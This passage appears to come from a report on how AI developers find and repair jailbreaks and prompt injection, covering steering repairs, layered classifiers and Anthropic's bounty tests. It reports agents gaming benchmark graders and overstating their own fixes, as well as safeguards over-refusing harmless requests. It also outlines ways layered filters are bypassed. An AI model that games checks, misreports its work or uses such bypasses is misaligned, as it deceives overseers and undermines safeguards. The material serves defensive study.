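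The four repairs tested were all forms of activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs but not its parameters. The results therefore don't measure fine-tuning directly, though a fine-tuned model can also react to the wrong feature of a prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Repair | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU score |
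|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

CAST raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless neighbours from 3% to 29%. It barely changed the exam score, so a developer who checked only that score would miss the harm. How much these extra refusals matter depends on how often people send such requests. If harmless neighbours were 20 times as common as the harmful requests, CAST would refuse about ten more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it stopped.

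The damage varied widely. On Qwen2.5 3B, AlphaSteer refused 92.5% of the harmful requests and still answered 94.2% of the harmless neighbours, although the exam score fell by nearly five points. On Llama, the same method mostly refused harmless requests that shared the form of a harmful one, the same mistake made by the model that learned to refuse the story.

Patching can also weaken a model's other abilities. Arif and colleagues tested patches against toxic language, such as insults and threats, on three models. The two Llama models lost less than one point on MMLU. Aya-23 fell from 49.4% to 44.0% overall and from 66% to 52% on questions about computer security. Its patch was also the most thorough, reducing the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 88.3% to 1.7%, so some of the loss may come from pushing the repair so far.

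Later patches can undo earlier ones. Arif and colleagues trained a 50-token patch for Llama 2 to reduce toxic language, then trained the same patch to reduce gender bias, and then to refuse harmful requests. The toxic rate fell from 100% to 43% after the first round, but rose to 58% after the second and 85% after the third. Meanwhile, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 10% to 94%, so testing only the latest fix would have missed the rise in toxicity. Combining separate patches for each problem left the toxic rate even higher, at 93%. Fine-tuning a whole model may undo less of the earlier improvement, because a 50-token patch has little capacity for three fixes.

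Even training unrelated to safety can weaken a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Limiting how much the training could change the first few tokens of a reply kept the rate to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma's rate hardly changed even without that limit.

A developer that patches an AI model by fine-tuning can't assume, as Böhme and Moore's model does, that old defences never stop working. After each update, the developer has to retest earlier repairs with both new attacks and the ones used in training, and check that the AI model still answers the harmless requests most similar to those attacks.

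## Can finding and fixing catch up with new attacks?

A developer that keeps looking for weaknesses and retesting its old repairs may wonder whether the work ever ends. Security researchers have long argued about this for ordinary software. In a 2014 talk that Kill Screen reproduces, the security researcher Dan Geer repeated his colleague Bruce Schneier's question of whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw removes a sixth of the ways in if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand.

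That comparison treats all flaws as equally easy to exploit, so it matters most once a developer has fixed the easy ones and the rest take about the same effort.

### Counting flaws in ordinary software

If a program has a limited number of flaws and its developers fix each one they hear about, people should find fewer as the program gets older. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for this decline in a US government database. Four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, showed no clear downward trend. Rescorla pointed out that if the rate of discovery never falls, the projected number of flaws is "effectively infinite". However, the data were too noisy to prove that the rate was constant.

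Rescorla also questioned whether finding flaws does any good, because announcing a fix tells attackers about the flaw while many owners are still slow to install the fix. By this reasoning, finding and announcing a flaw reduces harm only if

p × (A + B) > B

where p is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves, A is the damage they would do before anyone noticed, and B is the damage they do after the announcement. If A is half of B, p has to be more than two thirds. B is close to zero for a chatbot that its developer can fix for everyone at once, so almost any chance of rediscovery justifies the search. Rescorla's objection is much more serious for models that people download.

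Ozment and Schechter had better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, and used its version history to work out when each flaw had entered the code. Of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. They estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 40 still to be found.

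OpenBSD did seem to be running out of old flaws, but slowly. Half of the known ones lasted at least 2.6 years, and the developers added 53 more in new code. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both programs became more secure, but that newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two views. A well-studied program may have few flaws left, but there is an enormous amount of software, and programmers keep changing it.

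### What AI bug-finding adds

AI has since made the search much faster. Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, and also describes flaws that had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now find them all.

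Finding 271 bugs doesn't show whether finding and fixing can catch up with new attacks. An earlier search with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to only 22 security fixes. Mozilla doesn't give the effort behind each search, but the difference suggests that a low rate of discovery may just mean nobody has searched well enough. Ozment and Schechter recognized this problem in their OpenBSD study, because they had no measure of how hard people were looking. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* reports that Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. That flaw had gone unreported for most or all of the study and for two decades afterwards.

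Overlap between independent searches would be better evidence. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, each team has probably found about half, so the total is around 200. If only one is the same, the estimate is 10,000. If the teams look in the same places, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. AI developers could run the same comparison on jailbreaks from separate groups of testers.

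Mozilla's optimism depends partly on how people build browsers. Firefox's programmers divide the browser into modules so that a person can reason about whether each one is correct, and Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to reason about. Nobody designed a language model's billions of parameters to be understood in that way, so the model's weaknesses may not run out as a browser's would. Its possible inputs are technically finite, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^50 different prompts of just ten tokens.

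Harmful wordings are therefore dense, but attack families may still be sparse. If they are, a developer could make real progress by repairing a whole family at a time.

### When repair finishes

Majumdar and Chavan work out when a defender who repeats rounds of testing and repair will eventually finish. They assume that each round of testing has at least some chance, ε, of finding any given attack that still works. They also assume that the defender fixes every attack found in one round before starting the next, and that later changes never undo a fix.

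Under these assumptions, the chance that a particular attack survives t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. With N attacks at the start, the chance that at least one survives can't be more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(at least one attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the defender eventually finishes. Each attack lasts at most 1/ε rounds on average, so summing over all N attacks, the expected number of rounds is at most N/ε.

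That limit is very loose, because the waits for different attacks mostly overlap. With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 1%, the limit is 100,000 rounds, but the formula above shows that 1,152 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of finishing, and 1,843 are enough even with a million attacks. But to have a 1% chance of finding each of a million attacks, a round of testing has to find 10,000 of them on average, and the defender has to fix them all before the next round. If testers find only one attack per round, ε can't start higher than one in a million.

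New features also make new attacks possible, as longer prompts did with many-shot jailbreaking. Majumdar and Chavan show that even on a growing attack surface, the defender eventually fixes each attack if testing keeps a fixed chance of finding it. But there may never be a time when all of them are fixed. Suppose two new attacks become possible each week, and the developer fixes the oldest open one. It fixes attack 50 in week 50 and will eventually fix every other attack, but after 100 weeks, 100 attacks are open, and the number keeps growing.

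A developer will still eventually find an attack if the chance of finding it falls each round, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. A chance of 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, is enough. If the chance is instead 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the developer never finds the attack. A company that keeps a team of testers but uses it less and less could therefore never find some attacks.

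### One attack or a whole family

The size of each repair makes an enormous difference. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, each round of testing picks one attack at random from the original N, including those the defender has already fixed. When k attacks are left, it takes N/k rounds on average to hit one of them. With N = 1,000 and repairs that each stop a single attack, the expected total is

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 rounds

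The defender fixes half of the attacks in the first 693 rounds or so, but the last one alone takes 1,000 rounds to find. Now suppose that the attacks belong to ten families of 100 and that each repair stops a whole family. The expected total is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10) ≈ 29 rounds

Family repairs finish about 250 times sooner, partly because the families are all the same size, so each round of testing has a 10% chance of landing in any one of them. If one family contained a single attack, testers would still need 1,000 rounds on average to find it. A developer could repair nine large families within weeks and leave a rare one open for years, and a patient attacker would look for it.

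### Making the search unprofitable

Even when weaknesses remain, an attacker may decide that finding one isn't worth the effort. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race between attacker and defender to find the same flaw. If the defender finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. Otherwise the attacker can use it until the defender notices and repairs it.

The defender finds a flaw at rate m, which takes 1/m days on average, and repairs an exploited flaw at rate μ, which takes 1/μ days on average. The attacker gains v for each day a flaw stays usable. Each unit of search effort costs the attacker c and finds a flaw at rate r.

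A first small unit of effort gives the attacker about an r/m chance of winning the race, and winning is worth v/μ. The unit is therefore worth about vr/(mμ) and costs c. The attacker doesn't bother to search if the cost is at least as large as the gain, which means

m × μ ≥ vr/c

Suppose a working jailbreak brings in $1,000 a day. The attacker can hire searchers for $500 each, and one searcher takes ten days on average to find the flaw, so r is 0.1. The threshold is 1,000 × 0.1/500 = 0.2. A developer that takes five days on average to find the flaw and one day to repair it after an attack has m = 0.2 and μ = 1, so the product of the two just meets the threshold. If repairs take four days instead, the product falls to 0.05. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, the attacker then searches hard enough to win half the time, even though the developer finds the flaw as quickly as before.

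AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws. The model that found Firefox's flaws can also carry out multi-stage network attacks without human help, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws, m and r both rise tenfold and the condition doesn't change. But if it also halves the price of the attacker's effort, the defender has to double its discovery rate again or repair flaws twice as fast.

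When attacks are cheap, faster repair can be the better investment. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, a defender that can pay for faster repair spends all its extra money on it and cuts its total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. The expected time under attack falls from 0.79 to 0.30 units, but the attacker's chance of getting in at all falls only from 79% to 73%. That is worth the money if the harm grows with each day of misuse, as it does with spam, but not if the attacker needs the model for only an hour to get dangerous instructions.

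The example uses invented numbers and models a race over a single flaw. A real attacker who loses that race can look for another flaw, so deterrence probably takes more than the formula implies.

### Do repairs hold when the attacker returns?

Ordinary software is a good place to test whether fixes work, because researchers can run an attack and see whether it succeeds. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent attack a program and another repair it. The attacking agent then tried to find a different way to exploit the same flaw in the repaired program. It succeeded in 41 of 101 cases, although each repair had stopped the original attack.

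More repairs didn't make further attacks clearly harder to find. In the four successive rounds, the attacker found a new exploit in 41%, 37%, 53% and 50% of the programs that reached that round. Only 15 programs reached the third round and 8 the fourth, too few to show that the rate rose. Iranmanesh and colleagues didn't check automatically that each exploit was more than a rewording of an earlier one, so they treat 41% as an upper limit on the share of repairs that left a truly different gap.

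One of their examples shows how a repair can miss some attacks in a family. A program for unpacking archives let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. The official fix, in 2016, checked that each file's path began with the folder's path, but paths into a neighbouring folder whose name began with the same letters also passed. The programmers had understood the flaw and put the check in the right place, but they compared letters instead of whole folder names. They didn't close the gap until 2025.

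Using every new exploit to improve the repair helped. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the final repairs on attacks that the agents hadn't seen. Of the attacks that the official fixes also stop, repairs made in a single pass stopped 78.1%, while repairs that were repeatedly attacked and improved stopped 84.7%. Of the attacks that the official fixes miss, the share stopped rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is trivial for an important program.

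*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more lopsided result. In its experiments, AI agents attacked and repaired five pieces of software, and the attacker could read each repair before trying again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code.

Attackers did not necessarily bypass 115 working repairs, because Heldt and colleagues also counted a win for the attacker if the repair broke the program. They examined only five rounds closely enough to tell what had happened. In one of those, a test confirmed that the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the repair and found another way in. A separate result is easier to interpret. In 92 of 524 test periods (about 18%) after the defender had stopped the first exploit, at least one other exploit still worked. Some of those periods came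 in the middle of a repair, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished repairs.

The agents also often overrated their own repairs. In 9 of the 12 cases where an agent said it had completely fixed one of the unpublished flaws, its repair did not get a full score. A developer that accepts such reports will consider some attacks fixed when they still work.

In the family example, if each repair had only a 59% chance of closing its family, as in the least favourable reading of the *P2PATCH* result, the expected time would rise from 29 rounds to about 50, still far fewer than 7,485. Losing old repairs is more serious. If each closed family has a 2% chance of reopening in every round, perhaps because of an update, then in the long run between one and two of the ten families will be open on average, however long the developer keeps working, and attackers need only one.

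### Sharing fixes between tasks

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested a method that applies each fix more widely. They worked on the programs that grade AI agents in standard tests. An agent can sometimes trick these programs into giving full marks for work it hasn't done. This differs from a jailbreak, but the defender has a similar problem, because blocking one trick often leaves others.

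In Zhong and colleagues' loop, a hacker agent looks for a way to trick the grading program, and a fixer agent changes the program to block it. A solver then checks that honest work still passes. The researchers improved the loop by letting the hacker read the grading program's code and letting the fixer share its fixes with other tasks that use the same code. The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, and the researchers tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

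The table gives the results for KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips. The attacker tried tricks from public reports as well as its own.

| How the defenders worked | Known tricks that succeed | Attacker's own tricks that succeed | Honest work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Hacker can't read the code, no sharing | 52% | 20% | 98% |
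| Hacker can't read the code, fixes shared | 6% | 0% | 98% |
| Hacker reads the code, no sharing | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Hacker reads the code, fixes shared | 0% | 0% | 98% |

With neither improvement, the hacker ran out of new tricks after two rounds, even though more than half of the attempts with known tricks still succeeded. A developer whose testers have stopped finding jailbreaks could likewise wrongly conclude that the work is finished. Sharing fixes between tasks helped a great deal because all 100 tasks use the same grading code. The final program for the task in the table contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

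The zeros in the last row need qualifying. Zhong and colleagues prepared the KernelBench attacks once and ran the same set on every version of the grading program, so the attacks were static. The loop's final version also rejected all honest work until the researchers had the fixer relax it. To save effort, they had checked each change against a single model answer, which didn't use a method that most honest agents used. Halfway through the loop, the grading program stopped 95% of the known tricks but accepted no honest work. Relaxing that version let 41% of the tricks through, so much of its apparent security had come from rejecting honest work and tricks alike. Later versions stopped every trick even after the researchers relaxed them.

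One fixer found and corrected the problem by itself, which raised the acceptance rate to 94%. Two rounds later, shared fixes from other tasks had overwritten the correction and the rate was back to zero, so sharing spreads bad fixes as quickly as good ones.

The results were weaker on Terminal Bench, whose 77 tasks have less in common. The success rate of known tricks fell from 50% to 39%, and that of the attacker's own tricks fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest work that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Jailbreaks of a single model may be closer to KernelBench, since every request goes through the same safeguards, but the possible requests are varied, like the tasks in Terminal Bench.

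### Retraining a filter from a few examples

A developer can try to block a family of similar jailbreaks quickly by retraining a filter. Peng and colleagues tested this approach, which they called rapid response, in November 2024. After seeing a new jailbreak, the defender has a language model write many variations of it and trains an input filter on them. With only one example of each kind of attack, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

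If an attack had worked 60% of the time, these factors would reduce its success rate to 0.25% and 4%. Someone who made fifty independent attempts would then have about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and 87% in the second. Retraining would probably stop people who copy a jailbreak from a forum, but not someone willing to alter it and keep trying.

Anthropic described a similar process in May 2025, when it strengthened Claude's protections against chemical and biological weapons. It planned to generate artificial jailbreaks like the ones it had found and train new filters on them. Retraining a filter is quicker than retraining the main model and doesn't risk the model's other abilities. The developer can also keep every old attack in the training data, so that a new repair is less likely to undo an earlier one. Majumdar and Chavan suggest a formal check, in which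 each new filter must block a growing list of attacks and let through a list of harmless prompts.

A filter that passes this check may still miss attacks that aren't on the list, as happened with the trained filters Nasr and colleagues tested. Rapid response also can't begin until somebody notices the new jailbreak. Peng and colleagues found a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. These refusals could become more common as a developer adds more attack families to the filter, especially for people who ask about chemistry or computer security for good reasons.

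### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Zhong and colleagues found some tasks that no change to the grading program could protect. In one, the agent had to securely erase a file, but secure erasure looked the same as ordinary deletion from inside the test environment. The only fix was to redesign the environment. Prompt injection may be similar. If a model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, the developer can redesign the system so that an injected instruction has little effect even when the model follows it.

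CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in March 2025, is a design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the meeting notes and decides what to do next, so an instruction hidden in the notes can change the plan. In CaMeL, one model reads only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A second model reads the notes and extracts the information the program needs, but it cannot use email or other tools.

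Separating the models protects the plan, but an attacker who can edit the notes could still replace Bob's address with another one, and the program would send the document there. CaMeL therefore keeps track of where each piece of information came from and who may see it. Before each action, ordinary software checks these records against rules, one of which might forbid sending a confidential document to an address that came from an untrusted source. The check doesn't depend on how the injection is worded, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker.

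This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It has the most trouble when the right next step depends on what the agent reads, such as when a user says "do whatever the email asks". Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules are too strict, the system will keep asking the user for permission. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

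Other designs give up more usefulness for security. In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described several. The strictest lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never read the results, so an injection in those results can't affect it. This could work well for a customer service assistant that only needs to open the right form, but not for an assistant that has to read and summarize a week of email. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode makes a milder version of this tradeoff by limiting the ways data can leave.

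None of these designs stops every harmful result of an injection. In CaMeL, an attacker who controls a document can still make the model summarize it wrongly, because a false summary requires no forbidden action. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't defend against jailbreaks.

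## Do layers of defence remove the weakest-link problem?

None of the repairs in the last section stops every attack, so developers usually run several safeguards at once. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers adopting this approach, called defence in depth, by combining safeguards in a model's training and in the product with monitoring after release. Whether this removes the weakest-link problem depends on how the developer arranges the safeguards and on whether they fail together.

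### Chains and layers

Engineers call parts "in series" if the system fails when any one of them fails, and "in parallel" if it fails only when all of them fail. The different ways into a model are in series, while two filters that check the same request are in parallel, even though the request goes through them one after the other.

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman objects to the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, arguing that properly designed systems aren't chains. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock on a house still has to deal with the alarm, and an intruder who gets through a company's firewall still has to avoid its network monitoring and antivirus software.

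The house still has a weakest lock, though, and a sensible burglar will choose it. If the locks cost s1 to sn to break and the alarm costs a to get past, the burglar has to pay

S = min(s1, ..., sn) + a

Strengthening any lock except the weakest still gains nothing. The alarm helps whichever lock the burglar attacks, but only if it covers the whole house rather than just the front door.

In *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, Hausken (2007) modelled an attacker and a defender who each choose how much effort to put into each part of a system. In the simplest version, a part holds with probability t/(t + T), where t is the defender's effort and T is the attacker's.

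If two parts are in series and a unit of effort costs the attacker twice as much as the defender, each part holds two times in three, so the whole system holds only 4/9 of the time. If the parts are in parallel and effort costs the defender twice as much instead, each part holds only one time in three, but the system holds 5/9 of the time. The arrangement matters more here than a fourfold change in relative costs. In series, the defender has to hold every part, while the attacker can shift effort to the one that is cheapest to break. These roles reverse in parallel, where the attacker has to beat every part and the defender can shift effort.

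This changes what the developer should fix. Suppose three layers independently miss 40%, 10% and 10% of attacks, so that 0.4% get through. Halving the misses of any one layer cuts the total to 0.2%, so the developer should improve whichever layer's misses are easiest to halve. That may be the weakest layer, but its weakness is no longer a reason to choose it.

Hausken also finds that, other things being equal, a defender does better by backing up each part than by duplicating a whole chain. With four parts that each hold 90% of the time, a system of two backed-up pairs in series fails 2.0% of the time, while a system of two duplicate chains fails 3.6%. These results assume that parts fail independently. Hausken treats parts that are too closely connected as one larger part, so three filters with the same weaknesses may count as one.

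### When layers fail together

If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Suppose instead that 5% of attacks are of a kind that always defeats all three layers, and that each layer still misses 10% in total. A developer who tested the layers one at a time would get the same results in both cases, but in the second case the layers together would miss slightly more than 5% of attacks, about fifty times as many.

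Improving the layers separately can't get the total below 5%. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk uses of generative AI, formalises this limit. If the share of attacks that defeats every layer is larger than the developer can accept, only reducing that share will help. Layers can fail together because they share training data, an underlying model, computing infrastructure or a definition of what counts as harmful.

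A mediocre layer that fails for different reasons can therefore be worth more than a good one that fails for the same reasons. Suppose the developer in the example can add a fourth layer. One option misses only 6% of attacks, but these include all of the 5% that already get through, so the total stays at 5%. The other misses 40% of attacks, independently of the rest, and cuts the total to 2%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recommend that researchers often favour the second kind. In a theoretical comparison of seven techniques for making AI systems safe, they tentatively concluded that many can fail for the same reasons, but they didn't measure any failures.

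Filters built from language models may well share weaknesses even when they come from different companies. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which models from different vendors usually gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and combining five of them by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. These errors were accidental. The problem is probably worse for security, because an attacker looks for inputs that every layer gets wrong.

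Very different safeguards should share fewer weaknesses. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, covers removing dangerous material from training data, further training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. A jailbreak that fools a filter doesn't give the model knowledge that its developer kept out of the training data, or give the attacker an approved account.

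### Repeated attempts

Even a miss rate of 0.1% is too high if attackers can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

An attacker who needs about 1,000 tries to succeed will be blocked about 999 times first, which gives the developer many chances to notice. If the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests, each account gives the attacker only about a 2% chance of success, and the attacker needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 tries. Hoepman makes a similar point about electronic purses, a kind of payment card. A log of transactions doesn't prevent the first fraud, but it lets the operator blacklist the card, so the fraud can't go on for long.

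Account bans are much less effective if the layers share weaknesses. With a miss rate of 5%, an attacker has a 64% chance of success within 20 tries, before the ban takes effect. Bans also depend on how hard it is to open a new account, and they don't prevent an attacker from testing attempts on a private copy of a similar model.

### Anthropic's layered filters

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of a layered defence. Its constitutional classifiers, introduced in early 2025, are an input filter and an output filter that work alongside the model's own refusals. Anthropic trains the filters on examples based on a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers on both permitted and restricted topics. Anthropic then translates and rewords these examples for variety, and puts some into the style of known jailbreaks.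 The output filter checks the answer token by token as the model writes it, and stops it as soon as the full answer looks likely to be harmful.

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran the ten-question challenge as a bounty programme, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of the 405 people it invited took an active part, and it estimated that they spent roughly 4,700 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a commercial product.

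Anthropic then ran a sample of the testers' prompts through different combinations of safeguards. The prompts drew harmful answers about 16% of the time from a model with no safety training and 14% from one trained to refuse. Adding the input filter cut this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The output filter stopped three quarters of what got past the input filter, which is a real gain from layering. Refusal training did very little, probably because the testers had already reworded their questions to seem harmless. The rewording probably also explains why the rate was only 16% even without safety training.

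An improved version was much more practical. Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on it, and the success rate fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

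In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did, one of them with a method that Anthropic counted as a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also didn't update the filters during the week or act against people who repeatedly set them off. If it had banned accounts after 20 blocked requests, few participants would have come close to 900 exchanges on one account. Still, a few thousand hours of work by volunteers was enough to get past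 all the layers at once.

### Two filters with the same blind spot

Further testing showed why the two filters sometimes failed together. Attackers could get past the input filter by spreading a harmful request through innocent material, and past the output filter by having the model answer in disguised terms. Each filter checked only half of the exchange, and the harm was apparent only from both halves together. A third filter that checked only one half would probably have had the same problem.

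In January 2026, Anthropic described its solution, a filter that reads the answer in the context of the request. To reduce the computation needed, it then added a simpler filter that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the first. In the final version, the simpler filter is a probe, a simple calculation on signals the protected model already produces as it works. The table shows the results of Anthropic's tests. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

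| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost of filters (first system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

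Anthropic estimates that the final version costs roughly 1% as much as running a large model. The gain in security is less certain than the savings, because testers found so few jailbreaks. If the final version had been no better than the first, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The bounty terms and the protected models also changed between tests.

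Anthropic's comparison of filters supports the case for layers that fail for different reasons. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining two filters, even though the second filter needed far more compute than the probe. Anthropic had trained all of them on the same kind of data, so the difference seems to come from their different inputs. However, the attacks were static, and nobody had designed them to fool the probe.

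The disguises also made the model less accurate. When Anthropic applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters this way may receive wrong instructions without knowing it. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

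A long task also makes things harder for the attacker, who then needs every step to work. Anthropic illustrates this with a simple model based on its most successful tester, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a process has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would remove most of this protection. An attacker may also find the missing steps in a textbook.

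### Why evaluators disagree

Some evaluators have found layered systems very hard to break, while others have broken them repeatedly. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak in the two best-defended of four leading models, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes to long investment in layered defences. But UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 of the defences they attacked. Attackers can also target the layers one at a time. *STACK* (2025) reports that this approach succeeded on 71% of harmful requests against a system built from freely available filters.

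Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attackers' resources. FAR.AI's headline results are for an attacker who uses an automated toolkit with little effort or expertise. Anthropic's tests allow a cleaner comparison because two groups attacked the same system. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the version with a filter that uses little compute and a larger one, and none found a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find some, though Anthropic says they needed automated tools and a lot of work.

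In some of their attacks, Nasr and colleagues also had access to a filter's confidence score, which showed them whether a change had helped even when the attempt failed. Most products return only a refusal, so an attacker learns much less from each failure, and risks being banned. Nasr and colleagues also mostly attacked defences one at a time, and an attack that beats one filter may not beat that filter and two others at once.

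These results suggest that layers make attacks much harder for people with modest resources but don't stop well-funded experts. They don't show whether layers fail independently, which is especially hard to measure for good defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports tests of seven defences on two models. One defence blocked 96% of the attacks on the less safe model, which left too few failures to compare with the others'. On the other model, six defences failed often enough to study, but their results were noisy, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.47 when the researchers repeated the tests. At a reliability of 0.4, two defences with identical weaknesses would show a correlation of only about 0.4.

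*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls the independence of safeguards in AI agents a key unanswered question. Until someone answers it, developers shouldn't multiply their layers' miss rates and present the result as the system's miss rate. Attacking the whole system and reporting what got through is safer.

### Where one failure is still enough

Layers of defence protect only the routes they cover. Suppose a developer's filters miss 0.1% of the attacks they screen but cover only 99% of traffic, because the developer has forgotten an old interface that carries the rest. If the model's own refusals fail 86% of the time, as they did in Anthropic's automated test, attacks spread evenly over the traffic would succeed about 1% of the time. An attacker who knows about the old interface would succeed 86% of the time. Improving the filters wouldn't stop that attacker, so the developer should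 first close the interface or put the filters on it.

A fault in the connection between layers can have the same effect. One report in Anthropic's bounty programme looked like a universal jailbreak until the company found a mistake in its own software. Users could receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the output filter had flagged an answer. The filter was already working correctly, so retraining it wouldn't have helped. Someone who stole the model could even run it without any filters. *SAGE* explicitly excludes theft from its guarantees, along with attackers who trick authorized staff.

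Arranging layers to save money can also bring back the weakest-link problem. In Anthropic's newer system, the larger filter checks only the exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches the larger filter. If a first check misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives, together they miss about 6%. If both checked every exchange and failed independently, they would miss 0.05%.

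The arrangement does make false alarms rarer, because the system refuses an innocent request only if it looks suspicious at both stages. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused only 0.05%. A developer can therefore make the first check very sensitive, as Anthropic did in its earlier two-stage version. But that check remains a single point of failure, and it needs more adversarial testing than developers might expect for a check that uses so little compute.

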